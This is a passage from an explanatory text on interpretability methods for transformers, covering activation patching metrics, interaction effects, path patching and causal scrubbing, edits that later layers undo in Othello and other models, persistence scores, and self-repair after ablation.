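Ablation needs no second prompt, but its result depends on the replacement value. Replacing a component's output with zero removes even the part that is common to every input, whereas replacing it with an average over many inputs keeps that part. Replacing it with its value from another real input, known as resample ablation, is the same as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer resample ablation because the experimenter controls which information changes and the activation is less likely to be off-distribution.

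### What a metric can miss

Probability is a poor measure for components that oppose the right answer. In GPT-2 Small, head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10) makes the correct name, "Mary", less likely. With the second "John" changed, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, short of the −0.027 needed to stand out from the other heads. With all three names replaced by unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005 before any patch, and the metric also missed L10H7, the copy-suppression head. The logit difference detected both heads.

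The choice of metric can also change where a fact seems to be located. In the factual recall test with swapped subjects, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much total effect as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but they caution that a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial repair, because the corrupted run often strongly favors the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that wipes out all information about both answers brings it to 0, for a recovery score of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

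### Interaction effects

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace such gaps to interactions, which arise when a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If *Y* is the output, then

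$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{clean}}-Y_{\text{noised}}}_{\text{noising effect}}=\underbrace{Y_{\text{denoised}}-Y_{\text{corrupted}}}_{\text{denoising effect}}+\mathrm{INT}$$

where the interaction INT is whatever makes the two sides equal. For the two copies of a fact, it is −4 when either copy is enough and +4 when the model needs both.

The researchers measured interactions in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sentences like the one about John and Mary, with all names replaced in the corrupted versions. One name mover, L9H9, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, +2.575, but its noising effect was only +0.294, the twelfth largest. Denoising restores the head's own contribution to the answer "Mary", while noising the head has little effect because the rest of the model still has the clean input and supports the same answer.

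By contrast, all nine heads that help to detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. Restoring a signal about repetition has no effect when the corrupted sentence contains neither "John" nor "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

How far the two rankings agree depends on how similar the prompts are. In GPT-2 Small, their rank correlation was 0.996 for a task where the prompts differ in one singular or plural word, 0.919 for the name task with swapped names, and 0.509 with all names replaced. It fell to 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 Medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

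$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ measures the average curvature of the later computation. If later layers only add the two changes, the interaction is zero. Using nearly identical prompts keeps the interaction small but can hide components that matter. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, ranked in the top 26, even with noising.

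Some benchmarks consist of transformers that researchers compile from short programs so that they know the correct circuit (the components and connections that produce a behaviour). Interactions were essentially zero in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method that does well on these benchmarks may still fail on a trained model with larger interactions.

Interactions also occur between groups of components. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit for the name task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the circuit is intact, the heads outside it push the output towards the correct name, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit has been ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, a reversal that single-head scores would not predict.

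The sign of an interaction doesn't identify a gate either. A negative one suggests redundancy, and four heads known as backups for the name movers do have negative interactions. For three of them, however, ablating the name movers barely changed their effect. The interaction involves everything else in the model, so finding the particular partner requires patching components together. (Self-repair complicates such tests further.)

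Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much goes untested when researchers patch one component at a time. They use an idealised model in which components influence each other linearly and the output is a cubic function of their values. With two components, this function has ten coefficients, and single patches can determine only seven combinations of them. With five components, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches can determine only 16 combinations.

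Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test of whether changing one head, A, alters the effect of another, B. The test uses four runs, one for each combination of A and B being clean or replaced. They applied it to name movers and the S-Inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name. The name mover's effect typically changed by only 2.62 per cent. In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, the results stayed within the size limits for all eight sentence templates.

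This doesn't contradict the large interactions above. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output in every run, so the S-Inhibition heads could not perform their main role in the circuit, which is to influence what the name mover attends to. The result shows that the two outputs add up almost independently once the heads have written them.

### Testing a path or a whole hypothesis

Path patching, unlike an ordinary patch, lets the change reach only one chosen later component and keeps all other inputs as they were. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a formal method for stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

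The method can detect erasure that an ordinary patch misses. In the toy model from the first section, layer 1 wrote 4 for the colour in the text, and layer 2 removed three quarters of it. Here the experimenter switches layer 1's write from red to blue and controls where the new write goes.

| Where the new write goes | Final stream | Change in *red* minus *blue* |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output only | (−3, 4, 1) | −8 |
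| To layer 2 only | (4, −3, 1) | +6 |
| Both | (0, 1, 1) | −2 |

The ordinary patch, in the last row, looks the same as a weak write that nothing opposes. Patching the paths separately shows a strong write and a strong removal. But no text produces the streams in the first two rows, and in a real model such a state can trigger a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies this problem.

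*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect along its direct path to the output, then subtracts this from the total effect to get the effect through later layers. To find a whole circuit, researchers work backwards from the output, as *The Same But Different* (2024) describes. They look for heads that affect the output, then patch the paths into those heads, repeating the process to trace the circuit back.

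Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show how to check a patching result. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because neither word alone is enough to activate it. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. To confirm the circuit, the experimenter noises every path outside it and checks that the model still predicts "Prize".

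Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, also tests what information each path carries, which this check doesn't show. A full hypothesis specifies which features of the input each activation depends on, so an activation from any other input with those features should work equally well as a replacement. Activations on the path that carries "Nobel" can come from "Nobel garden", and those on the path that carries "Peace" can come from "green Peace". If the model still predicts "Prize" when nearly all its activations come from other texts, the hypothesis has passed a demanding test.

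The test is stricter for some hypotheses than for others. A hypothesis that every activation depends on the entire input allows no replacements, so it passes automatically. Passing also doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest one that works.

### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for redundancy in how models process prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly.

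They first found the layer by which the model has processed the name enough to answer "German". To do this, they copied the name's vectors from one layer into all later layers, which stops further processing at those tokens, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer and from which none can be dropped. The name passed only through the chosen layers, while the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. At each step, the search skipped as many layers as it could without losing the answer. A second search allowed paths that end later.

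| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path (including the embedding) | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average last layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

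There is strong evidence that several layers take part. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, since two thirds of Llama's main paths skip no layers. As for redundancy, a second path could share layers with the main path and still count as different, but on average it ended about ten layers deeper than the main path.

The depth at which the second paths end depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received the name's own earlier vectors instead of activations about Bill Gates, the paths ended around layer 18 in Llama and 21 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues caution that the models may never use these paths in ordinary runs. The experiment shows that later layers can compute the fact when an intervention skips earlier ones, so noising one early layer may understate that layer's usual role.

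Many facts also require more than one version of the name's vectors. The researchers copied the vectors from the end of the main path into all later layers and replaced all earlier ones with activations from the other prompt. The answer was wrong for 44.5 per cent of prompts in Llama and 56.1 per cent in Qwen. In those cases, the correct answer probably also depends on what later tokens read from the name at earlier layers. A fact can therefore have alternative routes, as in an OR gate, but a given route requires several of its parts together, as in an AND gate.

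### Controls for a patch

A patch may change the answer because it delivers new information or because it disturbs the model. Three controls help separate these explanations. Suppose the recipient text mentions a red box and the patched site carries the colour.

| What goes into the site | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Activation from a text about a blue box (the actual test) | *Red* falls and *blue* rises |
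| Activation from another text about a red box | Little change |
| Activation from an unrelated text | *Red* may fall, but *blue* doesn't rise in particular |
| The old activation plus a random change as large as the one in the test | A much smaller shift towards *blue* |

For the last control, if *h* is the old activation, $h_d$ the donor's and *r* a random vector, the site receives

$$h'=h+\lVert h_d-h\rVert\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

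If the donor with the same colour changes the answer, the swap may have damaged the run, or the site may carry other information that affects the answer. In the lookback experiments, for example, the last token held a pointer to "the first drink" rather than the drink itself. A donor with the same drink in a different place in the story could therefore change the answer without damaging the run.

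Random directions can do damage. In the bracket experiments by Sharma and colleagues, removing them did far more damage than removing the directions a probe had found. A useful second comparison is the difference between two real activations that agree on the colour, scaled to the same length, because it is closer to how the model's activations normally vary.

When researchers remove a group of components, a random group can serve as the control. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of Gemma 3 12B by how much they seem to combine information rather than preserve it. Removing the highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy the most, removing the lowest-ranked heads reduced it the least, and removing random heads had an effect in between.

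A comparison with control heads can also be inconclusive. In their preregistered test, Kadu and colleagues used control heads with no known role in the task. They repeated each run in reverse order with a different batch size to measure numerical noise. All 281 measurements on the published head pairs exceeded ten times this noise, but only 111 of 268 control measurements did, so they reported the comparison as unresolved. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads were in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads were in layers 7 and 8.

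## Why later layers can undo an edit

A patch that leaves the answer unchanged can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the patched information, because later layers may have restored the original before the model used it. This can happen because a patch changes one site, while other sites usually still carry the original fact and later attention heads still read them.

### A three-layer example

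Suppose a text mentions a red box early on, and the answer at the last token depends on the box's colour. The earlier token stores the colour as a number, +2 for red or −2 for blue. In each of three layers, an attention head at the last token reads this number and adds it to the last token's own colour value, which starts at 0. The MLP in layer 3 then reads the total and writes *red* as the answer if the total is positive and *blue* if it is negative.

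An experimenter replaces the colour value at one site with the value that a text about a blue box would have produced there. (The numbers are invented, and we ignore normalisation.)

| Edit | Last token after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +4 | +6 | *red* |
| Last token, after layer 1 | −2 | 0 | +2 | *red* |
| Last token, after layer 2 | +2 | −4 | −2 | *blue* |
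| Last token, after layer 3 | +2 | +4 | −6 | *red* |
| Earlier token, after layer 1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | *blue* |
| Earlier token, after layer 2 | +2 | +4 | +2 | *red* |

In the second row, a probe placed right after the edit would read blue, but the model still outputs *red*. Causal masking prevents an edit at the last token from changing the earlier token, so the heads in layers 2 and 3 still read red there and add it again. This write-back from an unedited position undoes the edit without any component reacting to it.

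In write-back, unlike in erasure, nothing cancels the edit. The edit lowered the colour value by 4, and the final value is still 4 lower than it would have been, at +2 instead of +6. The later layers added enough red to outweigh the edit.

An edit to the last token works after layer 2 because only one more head adds red before the MLP reads the total. An edit after layer 3 is too late because the MLP has already written the answer. An edit to the earlier token has to happen before the last token has collected too much of the original value.

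### Repeated edits in Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board that their probes had found. They wanted to flip one disc on this internal board and see whether the model's predicted moves changed to match. They expected an edit at one layer to have little effect, because later layers would take in unedited information from earlier tokens.

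They therefore edited the last token's vector repeatedly, layer after layer. Each edit ran the training of a probe in reverse. The researchers kept the probe $p$ fixed and adjusted the vector $x$ until the probe read the board they wanted, $B'$:

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error relative to $B'$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. They ran the next layer on the edited vector, edited the result in the same way, and continued to the last layer.

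In one example, an edit at layer 5 flipped the disc on C4, but one layer later the probe again decoded the original colour. The edit was repeated at each layer, and after a few more layers the model stopped reversing it.

They tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For each edit, they took the model's top *N* predictions, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing.

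| | Average errors, reachable boards | Average errors, unreachable boards |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| Repeated edits from layer 4 onwards | 0.12 | 0.06 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the board to choose moves, particularly because the edit also worked for boards that no game in the training data could have produced. However, the experimenters supplied the new board again at every layer, so the result doesn't show that the model would have kept it after a single edit.

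Starting the edit earlier or later than about layer 4 gave worse results. Li, Hopkins and colleagues explain that the first layers don't yet contain a reliable representation of the board. In the last layers, the edit does change this representation, but the model has too little computation left to compute new moves from it.

### Editing a single layer

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg return to this experiment in their later paper on world models, noting that editing only one layer also moved the predictions in the right direction, but less successfully. They attribute this to the earlier tokens, which leak the original facts into later layers. Controlling a world model may therefore require edits at several layers, even if one layer is enough to read it.

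They also suggest editing every token's vector at one layer, which nobody had tried at the time. Later layers would then have no unedited position to read from. This would be difficult to do consistently in Othello, because the earlier tokens' vectors encode boards from earlier in the game. The experimenter would have to choose a history that leads to the edited board, and an unreachable board has no such history.

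*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* tested single-layer edits in another eight-layer Othello model. The researchers took positions with two possible next moves and ran the model once with each move. In the run with the second move, they replaced the board in the last token's vector with the board that the first move produces. They then checked how closely the logits matched those from the run with the first move.

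Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the linear probe was most accurate there. It classified 99.5 per cent of squares correctly from layer 6 onwards, compared with 98.3 per cent at layer 4. Similarly, in the original Othello-GPT, the most successful series of edits began at layer 4, where the non-linear probe's error was 3.4 per cent, although the error was lowest at layer 7, at 1.7 per cent.

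The best layer for reading a fact may be a poor one for editing it, because a probe benefits from all the computation before it, while an edit depends on the computation after it. In layers 2 to 6 of the second Othello model, at least three quarters of the attention heads attended mainly to one player's earlier moves, which is how the model gathers the information it needs to work out the board. In the last two layers, only about a quarter did. The researchers hypothesize that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the model chooses its move mostly from the information there. If so, edits in the last layers fail because they come too late rather than because of write-back.

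The same study found that a one-layer model also encodes the board linearly, but editing that encoding didn't change the model's moves as expected. This result is weak evidence about how the model works, because only the unembedding comes after its single layer. A model with four layers and one head per layer responded to edits much like the eight-layer model.

### Editing every layer at once

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. To change a square's state, they added a probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream at each of the eight layers, with a strength of 5. These edits changed the predicted moves as intended. Directions from a probe trained on one game worked almost as well on the other game's board.

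Editing all layers reduces the problem of write-back, because each layer's output receives the new value again. But it can't show which layers use the board, and Chawla and colleagues caution that it may perturb the model more than necessary. They had not fully optimised the strength of the edits, and they leave single-layer board edits and possible compensation by later layers as open questions.

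They did test single layers for another variable, which game the model is playing. In one pair, they mixed standard Othello with a version in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many openings are legal in both games. Adding a direction for the second game at layer 5 made the model favour that game's moves, while the same edit at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8 had little effect. A probe could read the game about equally well from layer 5 to layer 8, so the information was again readable at layers where editing it no longer worked.

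Further experiments suggest why layer 5 matters. The MLP in layer 4 writes most of the signal that identifies the game, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. An edit made before that MLP probably has to outweigh what the MLP writes.

Different layers worked for the other pair, which mixed standard Othello with a game that removes trapped discs from the board. Edits at layers 2 and 3 worked, but an edit at layer 5 had no effect. The early edits also changed how later layers represented the board. After an edit at layer 2, the accuracy of a layer-5 probe for the second game's board rose from 67.1 to 77.4 per cent. Later layers can therefore build on an edit as well as undo it. A layer that works for one variable may also be wrong for another, even in models of the same design.

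### How much of an edit survives

Later layers can recover the original fact through write-back from other positions, but they can also recompute it from the parts of the vector that the edit didn't change.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, measured how long an edit lasts in a vision transformer, a transformer that processes patches of an image in place of words. The model had 12 layers and was trained to classify images. Linear probes could read from each patch's vector how far the scene was from the camera. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced only the part of the vector along the probe's direction,

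$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w+(h_d\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the depth direction, scaled to length 1, and $h_d$ is the vector from the other image. The remaining 767 dimensions stayed the same. Probes at later layers then measured how much of the change was left, as a fraction of its initial effect.

| Layer edited | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
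|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

An edit after layer 8 kept 76 per cent of its effect one layer later, while an edit after layer 1 kept only 12 per cent. Probe accuracy doesn't explain all such differences, since the probes at layers 5 and 8 had the same average error but the edit at layer 8 lasted longer.

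Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes depth from the full vector. The model may also encode depth along somewhat different directions at different layers. A later probe would then detect only part of the change, even if no layer had removed any of it. The experiment measured probe outputs, not how the model classified the images, so it doesn't show whether the model uses depth at all.

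Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found an even faster recovery in AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical data. Among other properties, AION-1 encodes how spread out a galaxy looks. They removed this property from the output of the first block (layer) with a method that makes it unreadable to any linear probe. The table gives accuracy as $R^2$, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

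| Where a linear probe reads the galaxy's spread | Normal run | After erasure in block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0 |
| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |

A single attention step made the erased property readable again, probably because the erasure worked on the average of all the token vectors. Differences between tokens can still show how far a galaxy extends, and attention can combine them.

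The recovered information did not fully replace what was erased, though. At the end of the model, the erasure lowered a probe's score for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, from 0.918 to 0.865. A control erasure fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. A fact can therefore become almost perfectly readable again while some information that later computation needs is still missing.

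Unlike transformers, recurrent networks carry the past forward only in their state vectors, so they can't reread earlier inputs and write the original information back after an edit. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), Zhang and Li trained recurrent networks to follow a sequence of reorderings of five objects. Partway through training, the networks could narrow the current order down to one of 20 groups, each with three possible orders. The researchers copied the part of the state that encodes the group from one sequence into another, then continued with the second sequence's inputs. Over the next 50 positions, the predictions followed the copied group 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the time.

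The successful edits to the taxi's position in the Manhattan model also fit this explanation, because the rides were only one move long and later layers had almost no earlier information to read.

### Editing before the information moves

In the three-layer example, editing the earlier token stopped working once the last token had collected enough of its information. Zahedi and colleagues located this handoff in Gemma-3-4B-it. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced one token's whole vector with the corresponding vector from the same question about Oakland. Replacing the city token's vector changed the answer only up to layer 24, while replacing the last token's vector changed it only from layer 25 onward.

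Their swaps at the same two tokens changed only the state. A swap removes the part of the vector along the old word's direction and adds a multiple of that amount along the new word's direction:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat d_o)\,\hat d_o+s\,\lvert h\cdot\hat d_o\rvert\,\hat d_n$$

Here $\hat d_o$ and $\hat d_n$ are the directions for the old and new words, and $s$ is the strength, which was 4 in this test. Random edits never succeeded.

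| Where the swap takes place | New state's capital (US cities) | New country's capital (other cities) |
|---|---|---|
| City token, at the best layer | 92% | 98% |
| Last token, at any layer | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The edit at the last token failed because it came too late to affect the search for the capital. The model answered the Dallas question with *California*, the new state itself, so the edit survived to the output and the failure doesn't look like write-back.

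Some edits at the last token survive many layers. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a list of countries and capitals, then added the unembedding direction for another capital to the last token's vector. That capital became the top prediction for at least 90 per cent of questions from layer 7 onwards. This edit was as long as the vector itself and already in the direction of an output word. The swaps on the same kind of list changed the vector by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length and depended on later layers to compute their effect on the answer.

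Some edits work at only a few layers. In a list of opposites, swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer from *due* to *urban*, but only at layers 18 to 20. At earlier layers, the Jacobian lens did not decode the words at their own tokens, so its directions were of little use. By layer 21, information about the original word had already reached later tokens.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar shift when activations are swapped between versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. The researchers repeated the swap at 12 layers between 2 and 32, because patching only two layers could miss an effect confined to others. From layer 14 onwards in both models tested, swapping the vectors at the text being read had no effect, and the tokens after the text carried the difference between the two versions.

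### Changing the next mention but not the answer

An edit can also clearly change the next few words without changing the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using written reasoning by Qwen3.5-4B. The model solved puzzles with several candidate answers and named some of them along the way. Just before it named one candidate, B, the researchers replaced the vector at layer 20 with one from elsewhere in the same text, then checked which candidate the model named next.

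| Replacement vector | Names the other candidate next | Names B next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before a mention of another candidate | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| Noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap therefore carried information about the particular candidate. Yet the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without a swap. One likely reason is that the puzzle and the earlier reasoning remained in the text, so the model could still attend to them. Changing which candidate the model mentions in passing also doesn't necessarily affect how it selects its answer.

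Han and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. They had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect, so they don't conclude that the answer is insensitive to the edited vector. They also note that the vector just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write that name, which makes the success with the next mention unsurprising.

### What a failed edit shows

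A failed edit shows only that a particular change at a particular site was not enough to alter the measured output. The model may still depend on the fact, because later layers may have restored it or read it from another token, or layers before the edit may have already used it.

The edit itself may also have been wrong. For the list of opposites, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions almost never worked, but copying the whole vector from another prompt worked in 80 per cent of cases, so the vector contained information that the swaps had missed.

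Sometimes an edit changes the model's internal state as intended, but the correct output stays the same. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps discs along any one of eight lines. If an edit flips a disc on one line, the move may still be legal because it traps discs along another, so an unchanged prediction can be correct.

Editing a single component is weaker evidence still. In AION-1, one attention head encoded the spread of galaxies better than any other in its block, but setting its output to zero changed the accuracy of redshift predictions by less than 0.002, however spread out the galaxies were. The model nevertheless depends on this property. When Zhang, Bietti and colleagues replaced the galaxy images with small, compact blobs, the $R^2$ of its redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556. The other heads in the block also carried information about spread, so removing one of them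 left plenty for later layers to use. (Later components can also change their own output in response to an ablation, which is self-repair.)

A positive control, an edit that ought to work, can reveal a faulty method. Before the swaps described above, Han and colleagues tried to steer the same model along the gradient of a probe. As a positive control, they steered it towards a different candidate right where it was about to write the answer. The answer didn't change in any of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the steering experiment. Without this control, the experiment's failures elsewhere might have looked like evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

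A failed edit is much more informative when a similar edit succeeds nearby. The failed swap at Gemma's last token is convincing because Zahedi and colleagues could redirect the answer by making the same swap at the city token, or by copying the whole vector at the last token after the handoff.

### A persistence test

To find out whether later layers undid an edit, researchers can make the edit once and follow it through the remaining layers. This requires a separate probe for each layer, trained on ordinary runs. Let $m(T)$ be what the probe reads at the edited position after layer $T$. The persistence score is then

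$$S(T)=\frac{m_{\text{edited}}(T)-m_{\text{recipient}}(T)}{m_{\text{donor}}(T)-m_{\text{recipient}}(T)}$$

A score of 1 means the edited run still matches the donor, and 0 means it has returned to the recipient's original value. In the three-layer example, the edit to the last token after layer 1 scores 1, then 0.50, then 0.33. The edit after layer 2 starts at 1 and falls only to 0.67, which is enough to change the answer.

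The score can fall even when nothing removes the edit. In the example, the edit's effect on the colour value stays at −4 while the gap between the ordinary red and blue runs grows from 4 to 12. Researchers should therefore report the raw change as well as the score.

They should then repeat the edit at every later layer. Hochman and colleagues provide a convenient notation for this, in which $M(P\mid\Phi)$ is the model's prediction on the prompt $P$ when $\Phi$ lists the sites to replace and their new values. For an edit at position $i$ in a model with $L$ layers, the two versions use the sites

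$$\Phi_{\text{once}}=\{(i,\ell)\},\qquad \Phi_{\text{sustained}}=\{(i,\ell),(i,\ell+1),\dots,(i,L)\}$$

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and similarly distinguishes a replacement at one site from one sustained over later passes. If only the sustained edit changes the answer, later layers probably undid the single one. But a sustained edit is also a stronger intervention, so it needs a control with random changes of the same size at the same sites.

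The persistence score and the model's output together narrow down what happened to a single edit:

| Probe at later layers | Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the original value | Unchanged | Later layers restored the fact before the model used it |
| Keeps the new value | Unchanged | The edit came too late, or the model uses another copy or doesn't need the fact |
| Returns to the original value | Changed | The model used the new value before later layers restored the old one |
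| Keeps the new value | Changed | The edit lasted and influenced the answer |

To find where a restored value came from, the experimenter can also edit the earlier tokens that mention the fact, or block the last token from attending to them after the edit. If the score stays near 1, those tokens were the source. If it still falls, the value may have come from other tokens or parts of the same vector that the edit didn't touch. Blocking attention can also remove information the model needs, so the experimenter should block the same number of unrelated tokens and check that the score still falls as it did without blocking.

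## How later components respond when one is removed

Later layers can undo an edit by rereading information that the experimenter left in place. When an experimenter removes a component, later components may also change what they write, so the model may still give the same answer. Researchers call this self-repair. It makes ablations hard to interpret, because removing an important component may change the output as little as removing an irrelevant one.

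The standard example is the name task, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". Three name mover heads copy her name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight other heads, the backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

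To test whether this rise preserved the answer, the researchers ablated the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as ablating each group separately and adding the effects.

Probably only some of the eight backup heads contribute more after the ablation, since three of the four that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined barely responded to it.

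### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what its write adds to the answer's logit while every other component's output stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in the output when the experimenter ablates it and lets everything downstream respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

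Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the answer's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5 to the answer's logit. Ablating it removes this contribution, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the drop in the logit reflects less than half of the head's direct contribution.

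Whether that is a mistake depends on what the later components were doing before the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates two cases with a toy model whose output is the sum of what the first component and a later component write. Suppose the first component writes 3 and the ablation sets this to 0.

| | Later write, intact | Output, intact | Later write, after ablation | Output, after ablation |
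|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The total effect is zero in both cases. For erasure, this is accurate because the component had no net influence on the output, and the direct effect is misleading. When a backup takes over, ablation doesn't reveal that the component normally supplies the whole answer.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with those it produced on 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

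Late MLP layers responded too. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, attention and the late MLPs together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the recovery after early ablations, while late MLPs accounted for almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23. For that layer, the direct effect that the ablation removed explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response.

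The researchers who first mapped the name-task circuit suspected that dropout caused its backups, since a model whose parts randomly switch off during training would benefit from spares. But Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind trained without dropout, also compensates for removed components. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward redundancy.

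### Imperfect and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They found it for many heads in later layers, but it rarely restored the full effect. The amount also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing a helpful head raised the answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

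One is normalisation. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If *S* is the normalisation factor before the ablation and *S′* the factor after it, and no later component reads the head's output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

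For example, if the answer's logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27 instead of −0.5. Normalisation offsets nearly half of the lost contribution, even though no later component has changed its output.

Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent when the replacement came from another text and on all of them when it was zero. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100 per cent to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

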